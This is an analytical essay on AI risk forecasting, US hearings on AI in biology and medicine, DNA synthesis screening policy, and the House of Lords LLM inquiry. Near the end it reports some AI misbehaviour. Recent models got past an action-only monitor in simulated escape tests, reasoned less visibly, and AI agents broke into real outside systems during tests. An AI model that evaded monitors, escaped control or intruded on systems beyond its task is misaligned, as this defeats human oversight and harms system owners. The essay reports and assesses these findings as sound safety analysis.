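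Other reviews are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Participants expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, reviewed their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%.

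Forecasters tend to underestimate AI, but that alone does not justify raising the epidemic forecasts. Most of the errors Todd describes concern how soon models would pass tests or earn money. Todd notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment and economic output by now. In the novice trial, forecasters greatly overestimated how much LLMs would help people. An epidemic forecast depends on both what models can do and how much that helps an attacker, so these errors may partly cancel out.

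Committees may soon be tempted to ask AI systems for these estimates. Alexander reports that the best systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, at far less cost and in minutes instead of weeks. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse, and the specialists Alexander consulted thought they still trailed the best people. AI systems have also shared human forecasters' weakness in predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

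### Decisions without a stated probability

Supporters of numerical forecasts can reply that legislators' decisions imply a probability even when they refuse to name one. Suppose a bill would cost $2 billion a year and reduce the risk by 68%, as the safeguards did in the influenza scenario. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people and preventing each death is worth $8.3 million, the bill is worth its cost when the yearly risk without it is above about 0.35%. A legislator who rejects the bill as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower than that, even if the debate only describes it as "remote". Colleagues can question that judgment more easily when it is stated as a number, because "remote" could mean 0.1% or 0.001%.

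Legislators may also reject the bill because they doubt that it would reduce the risk by 68%, or because they object to the powers it gives an agency. And showing that a vote implies a probability does not show that the probability is right, which was the objection Downes and Hobbs raised to estimates of nuclear terrorism. Righetti accepts that any such estimate relies heavily on subjective judgement, but argues that putting numbers on the risk helps convey how uncertain it is and show which assumptions divide the experts. Witnesses on the bill above would not need to agree on a figure, because a committee could ask each of them whether the risk is above or below 0.35%, and what result from a new laboratory trial would change their answer.

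## How hearings in 2025 and 2026 weighed the benefits of AI

On 17 December 2025 witnesses told a House subcommittee about the promise and dangers of AI in biology. On 3 March 2026 a Senate subcommittee hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help" dealt mainly with benefits, and three of its four witnesses came from companies that sell AI software or robots. They gave the senators precise figures, but their written testimony cited no trial that compared results with and without AI. One such trial, conducted in Sweden and published that January, had tested AI in breast screening on about 106,000 women.

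### The House hearing

John Joyce, a Republican physician, chaired the House hearing. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*, he spoke of AI's "extraordinary promise" for patients, said it was already accelerating drug discovery, and asked whether existing safeguards were adequate. Even if AI is accelerating drug discovery, that does not establish that patients are getting better drugs.

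The witnesses included Jassi Pannu, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University who had developed AI diagnostics at Google, and Matthew McKnight, who ran the biosecurity business of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* also lists James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, and Fiona Havers, who had tracked hospital admissions for respiratory viruses at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They were presumably the rest of the panel.

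Dan Crenshaw, a Republican, said members had talked a lot about "scary things" and asked about the good parts. McKnight replied that tools that design new proteins can also help interpret biological samples. He told another member about software that estimates whether someone has engineered the DNA in a sample. The value of such software depends on how often it is wrong. If one sample in 100,000 contained an engineered pathogen and the software wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

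Pannu expected "immense benefit" from AI in biology, but most of her examples were possible future uses, such as combining search queries, wastewater data and readings from wearable devices to detect an outbreak early. She warned that companies may not develop these defensive uses on their own because they earn too little from them, and she asked the government to invest. Her forecast of benefits was therefore conditional, as Amodei's forecast of danger had been in 2023.

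The leading Democrats wanted to discuss current public health problems instead. Yvette Clarke (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked how Congress could deal with future AI threats while Republican leaders refused to address today's health crises. Frank Pallone (2025), her counterpart on the full committee, had "very real concerns" about AI and biological weapons, but he objected that the majority would hold a hearing on "hypothetical future threats from AI" and none on a measles outbreak then affecting at least 13 states. Both criticized the Trump administration for cancelling research grants and undermining confidence in vaccines.

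Part of their argument is sound regardless of how much AI helps an attacker. Vaccines, disease surveillance and spare hospital capacity save lives whether a virus comes from nature or a laboratory, so a committee can support them without estimating AI's effect. Clarke's claim that the country was less prepared than ever could be tested by measuring preparedness, but a list of cuts does not do this. A current outbreak competes with future risks for money and attention, but it does not make those risks smaller.

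### Two kinds of model, two kinds of danger

Pannu distinguished between two kinds of AI. LLMs may increase the number of people able to carry out an attack. She was concerned that future biological AI models, which learn from data such as gene and protein sequences, might help a specialist design something worse than any existing pathogen. Researchers call this "raising the ceiling of harm".

To see how the two dangers combine, suppose 100 people can cause an epidemic that would kill 100,000, and each has a 0.01% chance of doing so in a given year.

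| Invented case | People able to do it | Deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither kind of model helps | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| LLMs double the number of people | 200 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Biological models double the deaths | 100 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Both | 200 | 200,000 | 4,000 |

The second and third cases have the same expected deaths but need different safeguards. A chatbot that refuses dangerous questions may stop a novice, but a specialist with a biological model doesn't need to ask it. The last row assumes the newcomers can use the biological models too. Pannu thought this was becoming easier, because AI agents and coding tools help untrained people run specialist software.

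The evidence on LLMs also differs from the evidence on biological models. The laboratory trial with 153 novices tested LLMs, so its null result is not evidence about what an expert could do with a biological model. Leading LLM developers could share their safety test results with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI, although no federal law required them to. Pannu told the subcommittee that developers of biological models often released new versions without even basic safety assessments, and that experts had not agreed on which capabilities to look for.

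She did not want Congress to restrict biological models in general. A model that designs a harmless virus to deliver gene therapy might also be able to design a more dangerous one, so a broad restriction would also block the treatment. She proposed that CAISI identify the few models that need oversight, and that the government control access to a narrow band of data, such as detailed records of how genetic changes affect pandemic pathogens. Her team had sketched five levels of control, with the lowest for ordinary data. The approach resembles the rules for medical records, which let approved researchers study sensitive data in secure systems. The controls have to start early, because nobody can recall data that people have already downloaded anonymously.

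### A limit that moved in six months

In March 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The report concluded that biological AI tools could design fairly simple things, such as proteins and toxins, but not a new virus, and that the data to train a tool to design one did not exist.

That September, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that AI had generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Some outcompeted the natural virus the team had based the designs on. Pannu called the work an important proof of concept for how researchers will use AI to design pathogens.

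After September, a witness could no longer tell a committee without qualification that AI cannot design a working virus. But the result does not show that AI can design one that infects people. The team started from a well-studied virus with a very small genome, and experts selected and tested the designs, about 95% of which failed. The developers had also excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the model's original training data. As for benefits, bacteriophages might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics, and mixtures of the new ones overcame resistance in laboratory bacteria. This capability has also been demonstrated, but it is no closer to treating a patient than the danger is to causing a human epidemic.

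The National Academies' reason for the limit was more useful than the limit itself, because if missing data holds a capability back, officials can watch for that data. Their committee recommended monitoring for particular datasets and, when one appears, checking for the capability it might make possible. The statement about viruses held for about six months, and Pannu wanted CAISI to revise its list of worrying capabilities at least that often.

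The bacteriophages also exposed a gap in laboratory rules. Pannu explained that guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, assume that a researcher deliberately chooses each genetic change, so a reviewer can assess its risk beforehand. When a model generates the changes, somebody has to decide when a biosafety expert examines the design. She asked Congress to make the agency settle this in its current revision of the rules.

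### "Less Hype, More Help"

Ted Budd, a Republican, chaired the Senate hearing. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026), advertised "real-world AI success stories". The witnesses were Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists; Brittany Ng of Siemens, the industrial technology company; Damion Shelton of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoid robots; and Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

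Brittany Ng (2026) made the most precise claims, testifying that industrial AI was cutting machines' idle time by 50% and energy use by 20%, checking quality with 99.99% accuracy, and raising productivity by up to 40%. She did not name the factories, the period or the baseline. "Up to 40%" is the best case, and could be true even if most factories gained nothing. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret, because if one part in 10,000 is faulty, a system that approves every part is 99.99% accurate and catches no faults.

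In *Less Hype, More Help*, Giannikopoulos (2026) cited research estimating that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. Preventing 1% of these cases with AI would help about 8,000 people a year and preventing 10% would help about 80,000, but the testimony gives senators no basis for choosing between these figures. He also cited evidence that coordinated care improves survival after a tear in the body's main artery. AI plausibly helps hospitals coordinate care, but that evidence was about the effect of coordination rather than of AI. Similarly, warnings about biological weapons often describe a well-documented harm without measuring how much AI would contribute to it.

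Shelton (2026) argued that robots need not eliminate jobs, noting that Amazon had deployed more than a million of them over 13 years while hiring another 1.4 million people. Amazon's sales also grew greatly in that time, so the figures do not show how many people it would have hired without robots. Shelton acknowledged that safety often lags behind technical ability, and thought that his industry owed the public a safety case "backed by data".

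Muro (2026), the only witness from outside industry, praised the others for "inspiring optimism" and asked for more federal research money and help for displaced workers. He estimated that generative AI could disrupt at least half the tasks of 30% of workers, but told senators that such projections were only directional. The estimate measures which tasks AI might affect, and some of those workers may benefit.

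Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter that summarised the questioning, reports that John Hickenlooper asked how Rad AI tested its products and whether independent evaluation could build trust. Giannikopoulos described design led by radiologists, checks with clinicians and transparency about sources. These practices are sensible but do not show whether patients do better. He had earlier given Budd a more useful answer, that developers needed medical images linked to patients' later outcomes, which outsiders could also use to check claims like his.

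Budd also asked why predictions that AI would eliminate radiologists had been wrong. Giannikopoulos answered that the job requires human judgement, particularly in unusual cases. The forecasters had treated skill at one task as the ability to do the whole job, much as people can mistake a high score on a virology test for the ability to make a virus. But Giannikopoulos also said that AI could not replace a clinician's synthesis of the evidence, and claims about what AI cannot do should be dated.

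Tammy Baldwin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised workers' fears about reliability, job losses and a lack of human oversight. Nimitz Tech's summary contains no question about catastrophic risk. In his opening statement, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI*, Budd said that automated laboratories could "massively reduce barriers" to finding new drugs. Pannu had warned in the House that automated scientific work without safeguards might also lower barriers for an attacker.

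### A benefit that researchers have measured

The Swedish breast-screening trial is an example of the evidence the Senate witnesses might have offered. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026), randomly assigned women to have their images read by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

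Finding more cancers is only part of what matters to patients, so doctors also count interval cancers, which are found between screenings because screening missed them or they grew quickly. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. At a rate of 73.8%, screening without AI found about 282 cancers for every 100 interval cancers. In a group of the same size screened with AI, there would be about 88 interval cancers, and a rate of 80.5% means that screening would find about 363 cancers. Screening with AI would therefore find about 81 more cancers, but only about 12 fewer would appear afterwards, so most of the additional cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. Treating some of them earlier may save lives, while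 others might never have caused harm. The trial did not establish how many deaths AI prevents.

The gain could also be larger or smaller in the United States, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there, while two usually do in Sweden. Even so, the trial is far better evidence than the senators received from their witnesses, and it supports the narrow but useful claim that radiologists who use this kind of AI in this way find more cancers with less work.

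No comparable trial supports the forecasts of cures that legislators have heard since 2023. AI may well shorten the search for new drugs, but each drug still has to be tested in people. If the search takes four years and the tests take eight, halving the search delivers the drug in ten years instead of twelve. The drug is no more likely to work unless AI also picks better candidates. Titus's warning about medicines delayed by regulation also depends on AI's unmeasured benefits, since a restriction can only delay benefits that AI would have produced.

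The table sets claims of benefit beside claims of danger.

| Claim | Kind of AI | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI helps radiologists find breast cancers | Image analysis | Randomised trial of about 106,000 women | Measured improvement |
| AI helps novices with virus-related laboratory work | LLMs | Randomised trial of 153 people | No significant difference, wide uncertainty |
| AI can design a working virus | Biological model | 16 bacteriophages in a laboratory | Demonstrated for viruses of bacteria |
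| AI raises factory productivity by up to 40% | Industrial software | Company figures without a baseline | Unverified |
| AI will greatly ease the discovery of drugs | Several kinds | No trial cited at either hearing | Forecast |
| AI will make a deadly epidemic more likely | LLMs and biological models | Surveys of experts | Forecast |

Whether AI is safe and useful depends on which row is being considered. The breast-screening result supports using AI in radiology and the bacteriophage result supports controls on pathogen data, but neither result bears on the other question.

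### Why people who disagree about AI support DNA screening

At the House hearing, Russ Fulcher, a Republican, asked Pannu which parts of President Trump's May 2025 executive order on biological research had the best chance of stopping these threats. She pointed to the provisions on gene synthesis, in which suppliers make DNA to a customer's order. Suppliers that screen orders check whether the DNA matches the genes of dangerous pathogens or toxins, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites an expert estimate that 20% of orders for synthetic DNA go unscreened.

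In June 2026 AI executives, scientists and former officials made the same request in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. McKnight and Diggans signed it, along with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. So did Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, and Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

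They could agree because screening DNA orders can limit access to a material an attacker needs, wherever the attacker's knowledge comes from. Protocols for building viruses from DNA are more than two decades old, and in 2009 leading suppliers formed a consortium to screen orders voluntarily.

Whether a bill is worth passing also depends on its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that mandatory screening costs $50 million a year and prevents a third of the epidemics that people would otherwise cause. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, and preventing each death is worth $8.3 million as before, screening is worth its cost when the yearly risk is above about 0.02%. The $2 billion bill in the earlier example needed a risk above 0.35%. A legislator who accepted the median forecast of 0.3%, or even a tenth of it, would reject the $2 billion bill and support screening. Only people with very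 low estimates, such as the quarter of forecasters who put the risk at 0.005% or less, would need another reason to support screening.

Some supporters also have a commercial interest. Mandatory screening puts the cost on DNA suppliers, so AI companies can endorse it without changing their own products. Suppliers that already screen would like competitors to bear the same expense. Pannu acknowledged this when she said that federal rules would stop careless firms from undercutting responsible ones. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, limits on US jurisdiction and congressional gridlock among the challenges for the policy.

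Pannu noted that biological models can already produce sequences that evade screening software, so the software has to improve as the models do. The letter's signatories wanted suppliers to keep records of every order, which would let investigators trace a threat that got through, including one assembled from orders that each looked harmless.

### A consensus without a law

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January 2026. It would require screening by every gene synthesis supplier that sells to US customers, with audits and tests in which people try to get past the checks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, which also describes two competing bills. The Senate referred Cotton and Klobuchar's bill to its Commerce Committee, and a subcommittee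 of that committee held the "Less Hype" hearing less than five weeks later. Nimitz Tech's summary of the hearing does not mention the bill.

The White House acted first. Trump's order had called for a new screening policy within 90 days, and Pannu complained in December 2025 that it was long overdue. The administration issued the policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. Once the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone with federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen all but the shortest sequences and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which may run only jobs that an approved screening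 system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. An attacker is unlikely to have a federal research grant, so this gap may matter more than private buyers' share of the market suggests. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to bear the cost. A future president could also revise the policy.

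Only Congress can extend the requirement to the whole market. By November, the House had its own bipartisan bill, and NTI wanted the sponsors to combine the two versions and pass them early in the next Congress. Targeted News Service reported that on 3 December a group of organisations including Pannu's centre wrote to urge lawmakers to pass the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

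## The House of Lords inquiry and the national risk register

In *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee tried to place the dangers of AI on the scale that the UK government uses for floods, terrorism and pandemics. The committee concluded that catastrophes from LLMs were "not likely within three years", although it could not rule them out. That period ends in February 2027, and no such catastrophe has happened so far. The committee also found that there were no agreed warning indicators, meaning observable signs that a catastrophe was getting closer.

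### Hype, reality and a three-year horizon

*Large language models*, the committee's official page for the inquiry, set a horizon of one to three years. Baroness Stowell chaired the committee, which took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written submissions. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, advised the committee. The witnesses included AI developers, a cybersecurity firm, academics, regulators, copyright specialists and a minister, so the peers heard about market competition and authors' rights as well as weapons.

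The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee wanted to separate hype from reality. Its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September shows that Lord Hall raised this with the first panel. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, answered that the technology was "underhyped". He said that the computing power available to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and that people do not intuitively think in exponentials.

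The committee described its task as a "Goldilocks problem" and illustrated it with the car. An 1865 law required someone to walk in front of each vehicle waving a red flag, which now looks absurd. But seatbelts date from 1885, and drivers did not have to wear them until 1983.

### Borrowing the register's bands

The National Risk Register is the government's public list of emergencies that could hit the country. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, then rate its impact and likelihood. The committee had found little consistency in how other bodies measured the risks of AI, so it used the register's impact bands.

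| Band | Economic cost in pounds | Deaths | Casualties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Millions | 1 to 8 | 1 to 17 |
| Limited | Tens of millions | 9 to 40 | 18 to 80 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | 41 to 200 | 81 to 400 |
| Significant | Billions | 201 to 1,000 | 400 to 2,000 |
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |

The committee rated cyberattacks, terrorism, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and disinformation as minor to moderate near-term threats. It expected LLMs to make existing crimes easier rather than create new kinds of crime.

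For cyberattacks, the worst case was that criminals or hostile states would infect more of the country's critical services. The committee could compare this with the WannaCry attack of 2017, which affected 30% of National Health Service trusts and cost £92 million, a figure in the "limited" band. Chris Anley of NCC Group, a company that responds to break-ins, told the peers on 19 September 2023 that his firm saw little or no direct evidence of AI in those incidents, and that LLMs gave attackers only small gains.

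For terrorism, the worst case was a rise in attacks due to propaganda or weapons instructions from an LLM. Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales in the 18 years to March 2021, or about five a year. Even if AI doubled that rate, the extra deaths in a typical year would fall in the "minor" band, though a single large attack could reach a much higher one.

The committee placed biological or chemical release in the catastrophic band, along with highly destructive cyber tools and the failure of critical infrastructure. It had no past attack to cite here. To show that LLMs could already name dangerous pathogens and suggest suppliers, it cited the same Massachusetts Institute of Technology classroom exercise that Bengio and Russell had used in the Senate. The committee added that an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities.

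The bands gave "catastrophic" a clearer meaning than it had had in the wider debate, but the committee described the top band inconsistently. Its summary refers to more than 1,000 UK deaths *and* tens of billions of pounds in damage, whereas its chapter on risk uses "and/or". A cyberattack that cost £20 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic only under the second wording. California's legislators later had to settle this sort of ambiguity in statute.

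The committee's scale counts only British deaths, which also affects how a global epidemic is rated. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people worldwide, the threshold in the forecasting surveys, and deaths were proportional to each country's population, about 850 of the dead would be in the UK. Judged by deaths alone, the epidemic would rate as "significant".

### What "highly likely" means

The register also gives likelihood in percentages, in five bands from below 0.2% to above 25%, while the committee's chapter on risk used words. British intelligence analysts also use words, but a published yardstick assigns a percentage range to each phrase. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, "likely" 55% to 75%, "unlikely" 25% to 35%, and "remote chance" 5% or less. The committee's phrases resemble these, and the table shows the percentages they would imply if the committee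 used them in the same sense.

| Event | The committee's wording | Chance of the event on the yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe within three years | "not likely" | Below 55%, or 25–35% if it meant "unlikely" |
| Existential disaster within three years | "almost certain" not to happen | 0–5% |
| Existential disaster within ten years | "highly likely" not to happen | 10–20% |
| Existential disaster at any time | "remote chance" | 0–5% |

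The last two rows contradict each other, because an event cannot be more likely to happen within ten years than to happen at all. The committee clearly did not believe that humanity had a 10% chance of extinction by 2034, since it called such concerns "exaggerated" in its summary. It presumably meant "highly likely" as reassurance, but a civil servant trained on the yardstick would have read the sentence as an alarming forecast.

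The finding on catastrophe is vaguer still, since "not likely" could mean 1% or 30%. The epidemic forecasters disagreed just as widely, but each gave a figure. Using words instead of numbers lets 13 peers sign a sentence without agreeing on a probability. This makes a unanimous report easier to write, but it also hides any remaining disagreement.

### Blunsom and Russell on extinction

Two professors of computer science discussed existential risk at the hearing on 19 September, and the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) suggests they disagreed less than their reputations might imply. Phil Blunsom, of Oxford, was also chief scientist at Cohere, which sells LLMs. He saw no strong existential risk from LLMs, and certainly none that called for a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. He was more worried about disinformation, crime, and people relying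 on models for medical or legal decisions.

Stuart Russell said he did not completely disagree about the models of the time. He thought LLMs were "a piece of the puzzle" but not on the direct path to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). The biggest missing piece, in his view, was the ability to make and carry out long-term plans in the real world, which a machine would need to overcome human resistance.

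Russell used AlphaGo, a program that beats the best human players at Go by looking 60 or more moves ahead, to explain the difficulty. A robot has to send a command to its motors every thousandth of a second, so looking 60 steps ahead covers less than a tenth of a second. People avoid this problem by planning in layers. Someone first decides to attend a committee meeting, then decides how to travel there, and only much later decides which foot to move first. Russell said researchers did not yet know how to give machines this ability. Some of his colleagues thought the world might have as little as five years to prepare. He was more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years.

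Both men's evidence supports the committee's three-year finding. Its ten-year finding has less support because Russell's range was so wide. The committee did cite surveys in which some respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. If an existential disaster requires AI at least that capable, and such AI would not always cause one, those respondents should put the chance of a disaster by 2035 below 10%.

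### Whether extinction was a distraction

Several contributors complained that talk of extinction distracted from smaller but more immediate harms. One of them was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and would gain from lighter regulation. Others worried that opportunities were being neglected. The committee largely agreed and wrote that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

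The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, accepted that the emphasis had shifted. In the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for the afternoon of 28 November, he attributed the shift to setting up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and hosting the Bletchley Park summit.

The government's speeches support the complaint better than its spending does. It had committed £1.5 billion to computing infrastructure, nearly four times the roughly £400 million that Baroness Stowell later said the institute had been allocated. But ministers' time is also scarce, and Stowell had a fair point when she contrasted the prime minister's interest in AI safety with a failed series of official meetings on copyright.

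The committee's summary is also more dismissive than its evidence. In the chapter on risk, the committee wrote that the threat model for extinction was "highly disputed" and that experts had reached no consensus on the long-term likelihood. This disagreement is a reason to be unsure how worried to be, but it does not show that the people who worry are exaggerating.

### Why nobody had warning indicators

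At the inquiry's last public hearing, Baroness Fraser asked Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, whether the UK had credible warning indicators for AI, as it does for pandemics and severe weather. McLean replied that it could not yet have them for catastrophic risks because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the route from the present to the catastrophe (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

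She compared this with a case of swine flu that had been in the news the day before. She could spell out in detail what would have to happen for that one infection to become a pandemic. Broadly, the virus would have to pass between people, keep spreading, and reach other countries. Officials can look for each of these steps and decide beforehand how to respond, but with AI they did not know which steps to look for.

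McLean said opinion on AI risk varied so much partly because there was so little evidence, and researchers did not yet have a tradition of repeating one another's experiments. The disagreement did not divide neatly between companies and universities. Drug developers test a new drug in a test tube, then usually in animals, and then in a few people, and she said the AI Safety Institute still had to invent its equivalents of those tests. She said even the government's existing register of generative AI risks offered only "some vague sense of how likely they are".

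John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, considered testing before release "necessary but far from sufficient" in the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 8 November, because an LLM can behave in too many ways for anyone to test them all. A model that gives good advice on treating sepsis in adults may give bad advice on a children's ward. In other industries, the makers of a dangerous system have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

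McDermid had investigated the 2014 failure of the UK's air traffic control system. The designers found the fault in 45 minutes because they had built the software so that they could analyse it. If they had simply switched it back on, it would have failed again in the same way. Nobody could yet diagnose an LLM in this way. This matters because, as Russell had told the committee, a fault in one copy of a piece of software is present in every copy, whereas one seagull flying into a jet engine does not lead other seagulls to do the same.

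### How the recommendation faded

The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophe and their warning indicators. The institute should then plan measures to reduce the risk and suggest how to encourage developers to build systems that are safe by design. The committee also wanted a public AI risk register and mandatory safety tests for the most powerful models. It thought relying on voluntary commitments from a few companies would be naïve.

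In the *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'*, which Parliament published on 2 May 2024, the UK technology secretary, Donelan (2024), gave a single answer to the 14 findings and recommendations on risk. She described an AI risk register that covered both catastrophic and immediate dangers, and said officials were keeping it consistent with the government's wider security assessment. An official had told the committee in November 2023 that the government would publish such a register about a year after its March 2023 white paper, but the response's section on risk gave no publication date. The section defined catastrophic risks as those that could have "widespread and extreme impacts", without giving a threshold for deaths or financial losses, and did not mention pathways or warning indicators.

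Within three months, the recommendation that the committee had called an immediate priority had dropped out of its correspondence with the government. Stowell (2024) wrote to Donelan on 2 May about copyright, competition and research funding, and Donelan's reply (2024) two weeks later dealt with those subjects.

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, by which time Labour was in government. According to the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), Stowell said the country still needed better early warning indicators for biological attacks, destructive cyber weapons and infrastructure failure. She thought this more pressing because AI agents were improving, but said the greatest danger was failing to seize AI's opportunities. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but wanted rules for superintelligent systems anyway, as there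 are for medicines and defence. Lord Strasburger was deeply worried that AI was developing so fast without meaningful regulation.

### What the institute has measured

In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Its first report on trends in AI capabilities supplied some of the measurements that McLean had lacked. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main results. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. A model also completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025. The length of some cyber tasks that AI could finish without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it would increase about 23-fold over the committee's three-year window.

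According to the same announcement, AI has helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. But in a later trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with LLMs were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without. Computer Weekly reported that the institute had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

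To turn one of these capability measures into a warning indicator, the government would have to state in advance what level would be concerning and how it would respond. If ministers had announced in 2024 that testing would become mandatory once a model completed an expert-level cyber task, that condition would have been met in 2025. The closest existing equivalents are the capability thresholds that companies such as Anthropic set for themselves and can change.

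Indicators also depend on the ability to observe what models do. In December 2026 the institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When it told models to escape from weak simulated environments, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

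### The report's record so far

The table scores the committee's main forecasts about two months before the window closes.

| Forecast in February 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Models far better than those of the time are possible within three years | Correct |
| Increasingly capable open models are highly likely to spread | Correct |
| The most immediate security risk is that LLMs make existing crimes easier | Incomplete |
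| Catastrophe is not likely within three years | None so far |
| Existential disaster is almost certain not to occur within three years | None so far |
| Existential disaster is highly likely not to occur within ten years | Open until February 2034 |

The third forecast is incomplete because the committee's list of near-term security threats mostly concerned malicious people. In 2026, AI agents broke into real outside systems during tests, although the testers had not intended this. The committee had named malfunction and loss of control as possible sources of risk but left them off that list. Russell came closer to anticipating this when he proposed that a system should fail its tests, or face an immediate recall, if it copied itself, broke into another computer, disclosed national secrets or advised terrorists on biological weapons.

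His statement about planning has held up less well. By 2025, according to the institute, models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% two years earlier. In 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days. Work on that scale requires something like the layered planning that Russell said machines lacked.

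Claude's translation of the code does not meet Russell's full description, however. Software gives an agent quick, automatic feedback on its mistakes, whereas the agents that Reilly and colleagues tested on real research projects rarely chose the right next experiment. Russell was also concerned with plans that succeed against human resistance, and no one tried to stop Claude from translating the code. Even so, the lack of the capability Russell identified was one reason for thinking extinction remote, and AI now partly has that capability. A committee that repeated the ten-year forecast today would need to justify it again.

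### Rating a risk with no past cases

The register's format suits sudden emergencies with countable losses. It is harder to apply to the other two near-term threats on the committee's list. Images that overwhelm the police, or an election whose result half the country disputes, may kill nobody and have no obvious financial cost. The committee wrote worst cases for both, but the bands provide no way to rank them against a cyberattack. The format is also hard to apply to small losses that accumulate. If criminals used AI to defraud 50,000 people of £10,000 each, the total would be £500 million, a "moderate" impact, but no single fraud would reach even the lowest band.

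The register's top band has no upper limit, so it contains both an attack that kills 1,100 people and a disaster that kills everyone. The committee therefore treated existential risk separately, and quoted estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war between superpowers. But it had to judge how likely such a disaster was without any of the frequencies the register relies on.

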